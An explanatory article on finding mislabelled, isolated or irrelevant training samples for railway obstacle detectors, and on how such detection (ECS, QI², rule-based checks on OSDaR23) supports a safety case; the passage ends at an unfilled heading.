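# Detecting harmful training samples for safety-critical AI, and how the detection is justified

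## What makes a training sample harmful

Supervised learning is the usual way to build software that recognises objects in images, such as the obstacle detector of a driverless train. Engineers collect examples, label each with the correct answer, and use an algorithm to adjust a neural network until its outputs come close to those labels. An input together with its label is a training sample. Some samples are wrong, damaged, out of place or planted by an attacker, and a network that learns from them can fail in ways that injure people. Researchers have therefore built tools that search datasets for such samples, and safety engineers have begun to use the results as evidence that a system is safe enough to run.

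A camera image from the front of a locomotive might show two people on a platform and a track worker beside the rails, partly behind a mast. The annotator is supposed to draw a box around every person, but boxes the two on the platform and overlooks the worker. Engineers who train a person detector on this image train it to treat the worker as background. Watching the danger zone ahead is one of a train driver's main tasks, as Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues (2025) note in *RailGoerl24*, and on open track a driverless train has to do this automatically. Such omissions occur in real railway data. In *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)*, Bätz, Klasek and colleagues (2026) excluded the pedestrian dataset RAWPED, which has 22,302 annotated images, from their comparison of public datasets because RAWPED's annotations are "systematically incomplete" across all 135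 scenes.

### How one missing label reaches the model

For each region of an image the network computes a probability p that the region contains a person. A loss function turns the mismatch between this output and the label into a single number. With the common cross-entropy loss, the number is −ln p if the label is "person" and −ln(1 − p) if the label is "background". The training algorithm then computes the gradient, which gives the change in the loss for a small change in each of the network's weights, and moves the weights a short step in the direction that lowers the loss:

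θ ← θ − η∇ℓ

Here θ stands for the weights, η for the step size and ℓ for the loss. The algorithm repeats this over all samples many times.

For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the network's raw score for "person" is p − y, where p is the predicted probability of a person and y is 1 for a marked person and 0 for background. Suppose the network has seen enough marked people to give the worker p = 0.9. With a box around him, the loss would be 0.11 and the gradient −0.1, so training would raise the score slightly. Without the box, the loss is 2.30 and the gradient is 0.9, which is nine times as large and wrongly lowers the score. Since the gradient without the box equals p, this error grows as the network becomes more confident that the worker is a person.

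Yang, Liang and Carin (2020), in *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem*, attribute the harm from missing labels to the standard loss, which treats every unlabelled region as background even though it may contain an object that nobody marked. The amount of harm depends on the detector's design. In a two-stage detector, one network proposes regions and another classifies them. *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (2018) reports that missing labels barely changed performance when they affected only the training of the proposal network. But the proposals cover most of the real objects in an image, including unmarked ones, so the classifying network still receives the false background labels. Missing labels harm one-stage detectors more, according to Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) in *Solving Missing-Annotation Object Detection with Background Recalibration Loss*.

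### Faults of a single sample

The overlooked worker is a label error, meaning that a label is wrong or missing under the dataset's labelling rules. Those rules may not suit the purpose a model is trained for. In the railway dataset RailSem19, plants growing on the track are labelled as track, as the rules require, but Bätz and colleagues judge these annotations insufficient for training a model to find vegetation in the rail area, where vegetation matters most.

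The number of label errors found also depends heavily on which errors are counted. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had four well-known image collections re-annotated, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. In KITTI, a set of street scenes filmed from a car, they found 22,710 missing boxes, 7,167 misplaced boxes and 1,026 wrong classes. When they counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall on which the annotators largely agreed, the figures fell to 961, 2,174 and 479. They conclude that missing objects are the main kind of error, but under the stricter count misplaced boxes outnumber missing ones in three of the four collections. The stricter count is not obviously better for trains, which need a long distance to stop and so must detect people while they are still small in the image.

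A training sample can be harmful because its input is faulty, even when its label is correct. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) mentions cameras that produce blurred images and a software module that treats temperatures as Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. These examples concern systems in operation, but the same faults during data collection put corrupted inputs into the training set.

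A sample may also be isolated, meaning that its input is far from almost all others in the dataset. Comparing two photographs pixel by pixel is a poor way to tell whether they show similar things, so tools often measure the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent inputs internally. An isolated sample may come from a broken sensor, or it may be the only picture of a person lying on the rails, a situation that Tagiew and colleagues did not find in any earlier open railway dataset. The second case is a problem because a network may fail to learn something that occurs in just a few training images.

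Other samples are sound but irrelevant to the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as weather, light and type of track. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a Chinese traffic sign in the training data for a vehicle developed for the European market. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020), a study of railway signal recognition, includes a requirement of "innocuity", under which a dataset must specify nothing beyond the intended function unless the developers demonstrate that the extra content has no negative effect on safety.

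Poisoned samples are ones that somebody inserted or altered on purpose to change what the model learns. They can be harder to find by inspection than accidentally harmful samples, because an attacker can choose samples that each look ordinary. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) count poisoning among the problems that lie in a sample's mere presence in a dataset, which they separate from the bad effects of training on it. For safety, what matters is the effect on the model, so a poisoned sample that changes nothing in the model is more evidence of an attack than a hazard in itself.

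### Faults of the whole set

RailGoerl24, the dataset that Tagiew and colleagues recorded at a test centre in Görlitz, contains 12,205 frames with 33,556 boxes around persons, but no recordings at night. An inspector could check every box, find them all correct, and still miss this gap, because the fault lies in the set as a whole. The set also lacks any sequence of a train approaching a person, because the train always moved away from the actors to protect them.

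The same team avoided a subtler fault of this type by leaving the actors' faces unblurred. Blurring them for privacy would have put a blurred patch in every image with a person, and a detector could have learned to find the blur instead of the person. Each blurred image would have had a correct label, and the misleading pattern would have been visible only across the collection.

Picard and colleagues make the same distinction in their requirements. Validity applies to each input-output pair, which must agree with the specification before anyone trains on it, while completeness and representativeness apply to the whole dataset. If a signal reader must work "day and night", the developers translate this into a measurable feature, such as the sun's elevation, and compute it for every image from the GPS position and the time. They then compare the resulting histogram with the one they specified,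 and no category may deviate by more than 10%. The method covers only the conditions that someone thought to specify. Picard and colleagues admit that identifying these conditions is the hard part, since temperature may be irrelevant to a human driver but relevant to a learning algorithm.

Removing individual samples can widen a gap in the training set. If a tool flags the only night image as isolated and an engineer deletes it, the average quality of the remaining samples may rise while coverage falls. The decision about a flagged sample (its disposition) can therefore be to remove it, correct it, keep it, or collect more like it.

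### Random and systematic label errors

Two datasets with the same share of wrong labels can produce very different detectors. Suppose annotators overlook a fraction q of all persons at random. Among persons who look alike to the network, 1 − q have a box, and the average loss is

−(1 − q) ln p − q ln(1 − p),

which has its minimum at p = 1 − q. With q = 0.1 the network settles near 0.9. It is less confident than it should be, and it still reports people. Now let the same number of omissions fall on one recognisable group, say persons in dark clothes in front of a tunnel mouth. Within that group q is 1, and the minimum lies at p = 0. The detector has learned to ignore them.

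Experiments mostly fit this picture. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) found that networks tolerate even structured errors as long as the correct label remains at least slightly more likely than any other. The errors in that work varied by class, but the calculation above applies to any group of samples, however small, that the network can distinguish from the rest. *Trained Model in Supervised Deep Learning is a Conditional Risk Minimizer* (2022) reported decent performance on digit images with 30% of the labels wrong, but found less resistance to the mistakes typical of manual annotation than to uniformly random ones.

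The most direct comparison of random and consistent labelling errors comes from medicine. In *Label noise in segmentation networks*, Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021) trained four networks to outline brain tumours on MRI images and introduced controlled errors into the training outlines. Random distortions, in which control points moved by typically 20 pixels, lowered the Dice score, a measure of overlap with the true outline, by 4% to 6%. Shifting every outline by the same 5 pixels lowered it by about 10%, and shifting them all by 30 pixels lowered it by about 53% for three of the networks. The experiment somewhat understates the harm of random errors. The software drew a new distortion each time it loaded an outline, so the network saw many versions whose errors could cancel, whereas a real dataset usually holds one fixed label per object. Some consistent errors also did less damage than the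 shifts. When half of each tumour was always missing from the outline, the score fell by only 5% to 8%. The evidence therefore supports little more than the claim that consistent errors are usually more dangerous than random ones.

*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) derives 18 error types from interviews with 20 experts on automated driving. Reviewers of the list considered systematic mislabelling, vague instructions and missing edge cases among the most damaging. These are the opinions of a few people, but the interviews do show how errors become systematic. One guideline did not specify whether a pedestrian on a scooter was relevant, and some annotators approved an automatic labelling tool's suggestions without properly checking them.

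### What a justification has to answer

A detector of harmful samples produces flags, marks that a sample needs attention. To turn flags into an argument about safety, developers put them into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Any such argument has to answer three questions:

1. Does the detector find the property it claims to find?
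2. Does that property cause harm in the trained model?
3. How many samples with the property does the detector miss?

Precision is the share of flagged samples that are faulty, and recall is the share of all faulty samples that the detector flags. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 samples contains 200 faulty ones, and a detector flags 150 samples, of which 120 are faulty. Its precision is 120/150, or 80%, and its recall is 120/200, or 60%. If engineers correct the 120, 80 faulty samples remain, so the residual error rate is 80/10,000, or 0.8%.

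High precision shows that most of the samples a detector flags are faulty, at least for the kind of fault tested. Sieberichs, Geerkens and colleagues (2026) report in *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* that an embedding-based check reliably finds wrong classes but is less reliable for misplaced boxes, so one tool may need to be assessed separately for each property, such as class or box position.

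Detecting a property in a training sample does not show that the property is harmful, and writers often use the word "potentially" to cover this gap. Sieberichs, Geerkens and colleagues (2023), writing in *ECS* with the European Union's data requirements for high-risk systems in mind, describe their tool as detecting data points with "potentially harmful properties". This wording is accurate because the tool detects only the properties, and someone still has to show that they do harm.

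It is hard to show that errors in training labels harm a detector. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) added random errors, of the size found in real annotations, to the labels used to score a detector. The scores fell by more than the margin that had made this detector the best on its benchmark. The paper predicts similar losses from errors in the training labels, but the experiment tested only scoring and involved no retraining. The fresh KITTI annotations provide more direct evidence. When scored against them, detectors trained on the original labels lost more than half of their average precision, the standard score for object detectors (one fell from 78.5 to 27.3), while Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. Penquitt and colleagues take this as a sign that the trained detectors had learned the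 original annotators' habits. Retraining on corrected labels would test this more directly.

Developers most often lack the number of missed samples, because precision takes much less work to measure. In the example above, a reviewer can work out the precision by checking the 150 flagged samples, but measuring recall means searching the 9,850 unflagged ones. A random check of 500 of those would find about four faulty samples, so few that the 95% confidence interval for recall would run from roughly 37% to 85%. Freund, Naumann and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Quality Check of Sensor Data Annotations*, reviewed all the flags from their railway tool by hand and report a precision of 96% to 100% for its nine checks, but no recall.

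The best method that Penquitt and colleagues tested on real errors ranks a detector's unmatched detections by its confidence. It reached 57% precision and 62% recall on KITTI, and 28% precision and 44% recall on the street scenes of Cityscapes. Reviewing every unmatched detection on KITTI raised recall to almost 100% but lowered precision to 1.8%, or more than fifty false alarms for each real error. The KITTI recall figures are also imperfect, because the new annotations used to calculate them still miss an estimated 11.6% of visible objects.

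Overall recall can also hide a concentrated failure. A tool that compares each label with the labels of similar samples has little evidence of an error that all of those samples share. In a railway dataset, it could find nearly every scattered omission but none of the unlabelled people in front of the tunnel.

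## Comparing neighbouring samples: the ECS and QI² tools

In 2023, a group from the University of Applied Sciences Düsseldorf and the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility published two tools that compare samples with their neighbours in this way. ECS ("equivalent classes sets") sorts pairs of samples by whether their inputs and their labels are alike. QI² (the "integrated quality indicator") reduces a similar comparison to a number. Both belong to QUEEN, a method for developing neural networks under quality assurance that Thomas Waschulzik, who co-wrote both papers, set out in his 1999 doctoral thesis.

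In QUEEN, engineers preprocess raw data until the remaining task is simple enough for a small network, so they need a way to check that the preprocessing made the task simpler. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) describes QUEEN's complexity measures, which provide this check, and its local quality indicators, which help to find problems in a dataset. An early trial by Waschulzik, Brauer and colleagues (2000), in *Quality Assured Efficient Engineering of Feedforward Neural Networks with Supervised Learning (QUEEN)*, used the Pima Indians Diabetes Database, a small table with eight measurements per patient. Camera images are much harder for tools that work by measuring distances.

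### Four kinds of pairs

ECS needs two distances. The input distance d_in says how different two inputs are, and the output distance d_out says how different their labels are. Users choose both to suit the task, so that samples with a similar meaning lie close together. For class labels, the output distance can simply be 0 for equal labels and 1 for different ones. Two thresholds, δ_in and δ_out, separate small distances from large ones, and every pair of samples then falls into one of four sets:

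| Set | Input distance | Output distance | What such a pair may indicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EE | at most δ_in | at most δ_out | an ordinary case with its usual label |
| EU | at most δ_in | above δ_out | a label outlier, or a boundary between classes |
| UE | above δ_in | at most δ_out | different-looking inputs of the same class |
| UU | above δ_in | above δ_out | unrelated samples |

Take five samples whose input is a single number: 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, with the labels A, A, B, A and B. Let δ_in be 0.25 and δ_out be 0, so that any difference between labels counts as large. Each sample forms a pair with the four others, and these pairs fall into the sets as follows:

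| Input | Label | EE | EU | UE | UU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.0 | B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The sample at 0.2 has three neighbours within the threshold, all with the other label, so it is a label outlier. The calculation cannot show whether the label B is a mistake or is rare but correct. The sample at 1.0 has no neighbour within the threshold, so its EE and EU counts are both zero and it is isolated. If δ_in were 0.95, it would have three neighbours, two of them labelled A, and would begin to look like a label outlier.

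### From pairs to curves

A dataset of 60,000 samples contains about 1.8 billion pairs, too many to read the four sets as lists, so ECS shows them as curves. For each sample, it orders all the others by input distance. It then plots how many of the k nearest neighbours form an EU pair with the sample, for each k, and does the same for the other three sets. Each additional neighbour raises exactly one of the four curves by one. ECS then overlays the curves of all samples in one plot per set, with darker areas where many curves coincide. The papers call such a plot a histogram.

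A label outlier's curve in the EU plot rises from the first neighbours. In the example, the curve for 0.2 reaches 3 at k = 3 and then stays flat. An isolated sample's curves rise early in the UE and UU plots because even its nearest neighbours lie beyond the threshold. If a sample belongs to a group with similar inputs and the same label, its EE curve follows the diagonal until all the group's members have been counted.

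To flag samples from these plots, the user picks a number of neighbours and a threshold height. Sieberichs and colleagues first tried this on an artificial cloud of 1,000 points in four overlapping clusters, where they could see the flagged points on a map. They treated a point as an outlier if it formed EU pairs with more than 70 of its 100 nearest neighbours. For uniform groups they required at least 95 EE pairs out of 100, which allows for a few wrong labels. They also confirmed that no point had fewer than 50 close neighbours, as expected from how they had built the cloud.

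With ECS, users do not have to write rules such as "no person is taller than three metres", but they do have to choose two distances, two thresholds, a number of neighbours and a cut-off, and a poor choice of any of these changes which samples are flagged. The paper's claim that ECS works "without any knowledge about the data", which it presents as an advantage over rule-based checks, is therefore only partly right.

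### The test on handwritten digits

The main test used MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 handwritten digits, each a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with a label from 0 to 9. Sieberichs and colleagues measured the input distance between two images as the pixelwise Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding pixels. They concede that this distance usually performs badly on images, but consider it acceptable here because the digits are centred. With 784 pixels per image, distances also tend to become similar, so they raised the input threshold to 0.75 of the largest distance in the dataset, up from 0.3 for the point cloud.

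They then counted, for each digit, the EU pairs among its 200 nearest neighbours:

| Close neighbours with another label, out of 200 | Digits |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | 31,728 |
| 11–50 | 14,914 |
| 51–100 | 7,337 |
| 101–200 | 6,021 |

More than half of the digits have at most ten such neighbours, so even raw pixels separate most of MNIST fairly well. Some of the 6,021 digits in the last row lie between two classes, so not all of them are outliers. With a cut-off of more than 180 out of 200, 804 digits were flagged, or 1.3% of the dataset.

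The threshold of 180 comes from a comparison with chance. If the ten labels were assigned at random in equal shares, each neighbour would have a 1/10 probability of sharing a given digit's label, so on average 20 of 200 neighbours would agree and 180 would disagree. A flagged digit therefore shares its label with fewer neighbours than expected by chance. This is a sensible threshold, but it depends on the number of classes. For a detector that distinguishes only "person" from "background", in equal shares, a random label would disagree with 100 of 200 neighbours on average.

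Sieberichs and colleagues show nine of the 804 digits, picked at random. All nine look strange, and most could pass for a different number.

The search for isolated samples found about 130 digits with fewer than 200 close neighbours. Most of those shown have unusually thick strokes that cover many pixels. One is a 4 that lies far from nearly everything else, but most of its nearest neighbours are also fours. These digits are legible. They are isolated because pixelwise distance depends strongly on the amount of ink, which has little to do with which digit it is.

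### QI²: one number for a neighbourhood

QI² does without the two thresholds. In the version of Geerkens, Sieberichs and colleagues (2023), in *QI²*, the calculation takes a set P of samples and divides each input distance by the mean input distance over all pairs. It does the same for the output distances and averages the squared differences between the two:

QI²(P) = (1/|P²|) · Σ (d_in / mean d_in − d_out / mean d_out)²

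The sum runs over all pairs in P, and |P²| is the number of pairs. If output distances are always proportional to input distances, as with y = 3x, every term is zero. The value grows as the relationship departs from this proportionality, and the paper uses it to measure complexity, meaning non-linearity. For one input and one output that are independent and normally distributed, the formula gives π − 2, about 1.14, rather than the value of one that the paper gives as a reference point for such random data. A value slightly above one therefore does not necessarily mean that a dataset is more complex than random data.

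To find individual samples, the tool computes QI² for each sample together with its nearest neighbour, then with its two nearest, and so on. If one sample in a set of n has a different class label from the rest, only about 2/n of the pairs have different labels. The mean output distance is therefore small, and dividing by it makes those few distances very large. QI² is then about n/2, so it rises as more samples with the majority label are added, reaching about 50 for a set of 100. If a second sample with the other label joins that set, the value drops to about 25. Geerkens and colleagues describe these steep rises and sudden drops as characteristic of classification datasets. On MNIST the highest value was about 1,100, which by this approximation means that a neighbourhood of roughly 2,200 digits contained a single deviating label.

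The rule for label outliers uses the same pattern. When a set consists of a sample and one neighbour with a different label, the two normalised distances are equal and QI² is zero. If QI² rises steeply as the set grows from 5 to 25 neighbours, the sample is probably surrounded by samples of another class. At a class boundary, the added neighbours include both labels, so QI² stays low and the rule does not flag the sample as an outlier.

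But the formula treats the sample at the centre of a set like any other member. If a correctly labelled digit's nearest neighbour is a label outlier, the two have almost the same neighbourhood and therefore almost the same values, so the rule flags both. ECS separates them easily because the correct digit's label differs from that of one neighbour, while the outlier's label differs from those of nearly all its neighbours.

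The two tools agree where they measure the same thing. ECS counts 16,813 digits with no EU pair among their 200 nearest neighbours, and QI² counts 16,769 in uniform groups of at least 200. Both start from the same pixel distances, so this agreement mainly checks the programming. Reading results off a plot is riskier. Geerkens and colleagues write that almost every one, zero and two belongs to a uniform group of 300, but there are about 18,000 images of these three digits, and they count only 12,743 samples in such groups across all ten digits.

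### A requirement tied to the safety integrity level

Geerkens and colleagues also suggest that developers of safety-critical systems could adopt a requirement to validate the label of every potential outlier that QI² identifies in neighbourhoods of 10 to 50 samples. The range could depend on the system's safety integrity level, a grade from 1 to 4 in functional safety standards that reflects how much risk a safety function has to reduce. Geerkens and colleagues expect this requirement to lower the probability of wrong labels significantly at relatively low cost. ECS could support similar requirements, such as a minimum size for each group of samples or a maximum number of outliers.

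An assessor could easily check compliance with the validation requirement by confirming that each flagged sample's label has been reviewed, but the benefit of complying is much less clear. The paper gives no rule for converting an integrity level, which corresponds to a tolerable rate of dangerous failures, into a range of neighbourhoods. Extending the range from 10 neighbours to 50 changes which samples are flagged, but the paper does not estimate how many wrong labels would remain in either case. To make such a rule, developers would need measurements that do not exist yet of the recall for each range and of how the remaining errors affect the trained detector.

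### From flags to faults

All nine digits look strange, which is decent evidence that the ECS rule finds strange-looking digits. If the nine really are a random selection from the 804 flagged digits, at least 70% of the 804 probably look strange too (at 95% confidence). But a badly written 7 with the label 7 is a correct sample, and neither paper reports how many flagged digits have a wrong label.

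Mislabelled images may be a small minority of the 804 that ECS flagged. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) confirmed only 15 wrong labels among MNIST's 10,000 test images. At the same rate, the 60,000 training images would contain about 90, and ECS's precision for label errors would be around 11% even if it had flagged all of them. The true figure could be higher, since the 15 includes only the errors that were found. Even so, the calculation suggests that most of the 804 are unusual digits with correct labels.

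The papers contain no direct evidence of harm either, since neither compares a network trained on all of MNIST with one trained without the flagged digits. *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug* is Siemens Mobility's final report on safe.trAIn, a German research project on driverless regional trains that ended in March 2025. In it, Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß claim that cleaning data with the help of QI² makes models more robust and accurate, but the demonstration they describe is again the one on MNIST, which involved no trained model.

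The evidence is thin partly because railway data is scarce. Geerkens and Sieberichs write in *safe.trAIn*, the Düsseldorf group's final report on the same project, that labelled driving data was available only late and in limited amounts, which made it hard to check data quality thoroughly. Outsiders cannot run the original software on their own data, because the ECS code belongs to Siemens and, according to Sieberichs and colleagues, may not be published. However, the definitions are simple enough to reimplement.

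The papers also don't measure recall, which would have been easy to estimate on MNIST by changing a few hundred labels at random and counting how many of the changed samples the rule flags. The rule would probably do well on a mislabelled 1, since ones form large uniform groups and nearly all 200 neighbours would have a different label. It would do worse with classes that overlap. If a 4 is labelled as a 9 and 60 of its 200 nearest neighbours are real nines, only 140 have a different label and the rule misses the error.

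ECS also misses systematic errors, which are usually the more dangerous kind, once they are common enough. It flags a sample only if more than 180 neighbours disagree with its label, so 20 neighbours with the same label are enough to prevent a flag. If annotators make the same mistake on 20 nearly identical images, ECS flags all of them. If they make it on 21, each image has 20 neighbours with the same wrong label, and ECS flags none. Using more neighbours moves this limit but does not remove it.

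### Choosing a better distance

Every flag so far rests on the assumption that samples a small distance apart have similar content. This often fails when distance is measured between pixels. For example, shifting a vertical line one pixel wide and 20 pixels high sideways by one pixel on a 28 by 28 image changes 40 pixels, while erasing it changes only 20. The original is therefore closer in Euclidean distance to an empty image than to its shifted copy. The effect is weaker for MNIST digits because their strokes are thicker.

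Railway images are a far worse case. A distant track worker of 20 by 50 pixels covers 0.05% of a full-HD image, and the pixel distance between two such images depends almost entirely on light, weather and vegetation. *Towards a safe MLOps Process* mentions a limit of about 10,000 input dimensions for QUEEN's complexity measures. (It says that they apply only "beyond" this number, but that would exclude MNIST, so it seems to mean an upper limit.) A full-HD colour image has about 6.2 million dimensions. Developers could instead cut out each labelled box and compare the cut-outs, but this would miss any worker the annotators overlooked, because that worker has no box.

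Tools that compare neighbouring samples are much older than ECS. Wilson (1972), in *Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data*, studied a procedure that deletes every sample whose label differs from the majority label of its three nearest neighbours. ECS also compares samples over many neighbourhood sizes at once and treats isolated samples separately.

The best-known method for isolated samples is the local outlier factor, which Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues introduced in *LOF* (2000). It estimates how densely the samples lie around a point and compares this with the density around the point's neighbours:

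LOF(x) = (mean density around the k neighbours of x) / (density around x)

A local outlier factor near 1 means that the area around x is as dense as the areas around its neighbours, and a value well above 1 means that x is isolated relative to them. Unlike a fixed threshold such as δ_in, this measure adapts to the region. In a dataset with thousands of daytime images and fifty scattered night images, a fixed threshold may mark all fifty as isolated, whereas the local outlier factor compares each night image with the others around it. However, it ignores labels, so in the five-sample example it could flag the sample at 1.0 but not the one at 0.2. ECS covers both faults but requires more settings. Sieberichs and colleagues discuss the local outlier factor as related work but do not run it on the same data, so it remains open which tool finds isolated samples better.

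Most recent work still compares neighbours, but uses embeddings instead of pixels. SelfClean, which Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues describe in *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits* (2024), first trains a network on the dataset's images without labels. The network learns to give similar embeddings to altered versions of the same image, such as cropped or recoloured ones, so a shifted line ends up close to its original. SelfClean then ranks possible label errors by comparing each sample's distance to the nearest sample of its own class with its distance to the nearest sample of another class. Training without labels matters because a network trained on them may memorise a wrong label and place the sample near others of the wrongly assigned class, where it no longer looks unusual.

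Better distance measures have not solved the problem of label errors. For *CleanPatrick* (2025), Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues had 933 medical crowd workers review a collection of skin photographs so that they could test methods against real faults. Embeddings from models trained without labels did very well at finding near-duplicates, but no method dealt convincingly with label errors between similar skin conditions. The Düsseldorf group has also turned to comparing features. Geerkens and Sieberichs describe a check that uses feature similarity to find faulty samples without first training a model, and they list a paper on training-free checks of object detection datasets as under review.

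Using an embedding also makes the detection harder to justify. Euclidean distance is easy to explain, even if it measures the wrong thing. An embedding may ignore a difference that matters, such as whether a person is standing beside the rail or on it, and developers would have to show that it does not. They could take pairs of images that differ only in this respect and check whether their embeddings are far apart.

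### Rare samples that a model needs

Sieberichs and colleagues suggest that one could remove the flagged digits from MNIST to improve data quality. This would probably do little harm to MNIST, but removing flagged samples is a bad default in safety work, because the rule that misses 21 identical mistakes also flags small groups of correct samples. If up to 20 correctly labelled images of a rare situation lie among images of another class, each has at most 19 neighbours with the same label, and the rule flags them all.

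Feldman (2020) explains in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* why deleting such samples can make a model worse. He treats a class as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as people standing, crouching, or lying under a tarpaulin. A few are common, and a long tail are rare. Suppose exactly one of n training samples comes from a given subpopulation. That subpopulation may be so rare that it will never appear again, or it may make up about one case in n and be sure to reappear. The learning algorithm cannot distinguish these cases. Ignoring the sample gains almost nothing in the first case and causes errors in the second, so the best policy is to fit it, even if that means memorising its label.

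Feldman turns this into a lower bound on the expected error:

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (number of once-seen samples that the model gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the average share of a subpopulation in new data, given that it appeared exactly once in the training set. If the shares follow a long-tailed distribution, τ₁ is of the order of 1/n, where n is the number of training samples. With 10,000 training samples and τ₁ = 1/10,000, a model that fails on 500 once-seen samples has an error rate 5 percentage points above the best possible one. If large subpopulations make up nearly all the data and the rest are extremely rare, τ₁ is close to zero, and ignoring the once-seen samples barely raises the error rate. The argument therefore depends on the claim that real data has a long tail that keeps τ₁ of the order of 1/n.

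Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested this claim in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the training images, so they could compare networks trained with and without a particular image. They called a training image memorised if training on it raised the chance of classifying it correctly by at least 25 percentage points. They then looked for memorised images that also raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 15 points. CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, contained about a thousand such pairs. Removing the training images in these pairs, fewer than 1,000 out of 50,000, lowered accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, nearly all of it on the test images in the pairs.

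This is good evidence that individual unusual samples can matter. However, many of the pairs look very similar, and some are almost duplicates, so part of the benefit may come from test images that closely resemble training images, which would be less common in operation. The effect also varies between datasets. MNIST had only a few dozen such pairs, so deleting 804 digits from it would probably make no noticeable difference.

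Feldman's bound counts all errors equally, so a subpopulation that makes up one case in 100,000 hardly affects it. If that subpopulation is people lying on the track, it matters far more for safety than its frequency suggests, which strengthens the argument for keeping rare samples. But a model that has memorised one image of a person lying on the track may recognise only near copies of it. Keeping the image is better than deleting it, but it does not make the detector reliable for such cases. The appropriate response to a rare and correct sample is usually to collect more like it.

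A wrong label and a rare case can produce the same ECS curve, so someone has to look at each flagged sample before deciding what to do with it. Requirements that limit the number of outliers need care for the same reason. Developers can meet such a limit by deleting rare samples, which makes the detector worse. If they apply the same filter to the test data, the measured accuracy may even rise, because the rare cases are missing there too.

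## Checking railway annotations against fixed rules: the OSDaR23 dataset

Comparing a sample with its neighbours fails once annotators have repeated the same mistake often enough. A fixed rule flags every annotation that violates it, however common the mistake. If 21 boxes labelled as persons are four metres tall, a rule that no person is taller than three metres flags all 21. DB InfraGO, Deutsche Bahn's infrastructure company, has published an open-source checker built from such rules. Freund and colleagues, who developed it there, ran it on the railway dataset OSDaR23 and found 35,931 errors in annotations that people had already checked by hand.

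### The recordings

A track maintenance vehicle recorded the *OSDaR23* data in Hamburg in September 2021 (Tagiew, Klasek and colleagues, 2023). It carried six colour cameras, three infrared cameras, a radar and six lidars, which measure distances with laser pulses and produce three-dimensional point clouds. Software merged the six clouds into one, so each recorded moment consists of nine camera images, one radar image and one point cloud. The dataset covers 1,534 such moments and contains 204,091 annotations in 20 classes, including 73,421 of people and 18,543 of tracks.

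Each annotation is a shape in one sensor's data at one moment, with an identifier that links it to the other annotations of the same object. If three cameras and the lidar each capture a worker at 40 moments, that worker has 160 annotations. Annotations also have attributes, such as a mast's type or a track's number.

### Nine rules and the facts behind them

Freund and colleagues began with errors that annotators often make and wrote a rule for each. Some rules follow from facts about railways or physical objects, and others only from the labelling guide.

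| Rule | Justification | Share of flags confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| No track extends above the horizon | Tracks lie on the ground | 96–97% |
| A 3D box has a plausible size for its class | Persons and vehicles have limited sizes | 96–97% |
| Fixed attributes agree across images and sensors | A mast does not change its design | 96–97% |
| The train's own track has an annotation | A train always stands on a track | 100% |
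| A track has at most one left and one right rail | Tracks have two rails | 100% |
| The left rail lies to the left of the right rail | Definition of left and right | 100% |
| A transition connects two different tracks | Definition of a transition | 100% |
| Every expected attribute is present | Labelling guide | 100% |
| No attribute belongs to another class | Labelling guide | 100% |

The horizon rule follows from geometry. If a level camera is at height h above flat ground, a point on the ground at distance d appears f·h/d pixels below the horizon, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. This value shrinks with distance but never reaches zero, so a track annotated as extending above the horizon must be wrong. The tool calculates the horizon's position from the camera's tilt, according to *raillabel_providerkit.validation package*, DB InfraGO's documentation of the current version.

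The size rule applies only to lidar data, because a person's height in a camera image depends on their distance from the camera, whereas a point cloud gives it in metres. The limits are hard to choose. *D7.4* (Neumaier, Köppel and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European research programme Europe's Rail, suggests that a pedestrian's box should be between 1.4 and 2.0 metres high. This would flag most small children and anyone sitting or lying down, although the report's own annotation scheme provides for all of them. It would be a bad rule for a system that has to recognise a person lying on the track. A limit of three metres avoids these false alarms, but it would miss a 2.8-metre box around a 1.7-metre person.

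Only the rule about the train's own track can reveal that an object has no annotation at all, because every recording must contain such a track. In the example Freund and colleagues show, an annotator had given the track the class "person". Images don't have to contain a person, so there is no equivalent rule for people. Neumaier and colleagues propose flagging certain platform images in which nobody is marked. This could reveal that the annotator forgot everyone on a platform, but not that they overlooked just one worker.

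The rail-count rule sets only a maximum because a platform or another train can hide one of the two rails, so it detects an extra rail but not a missing one. The current version adds a stricter check for the train's own track, which must have exactly one left and one right rail in the centre cameras.

### Errors outside the annotation file

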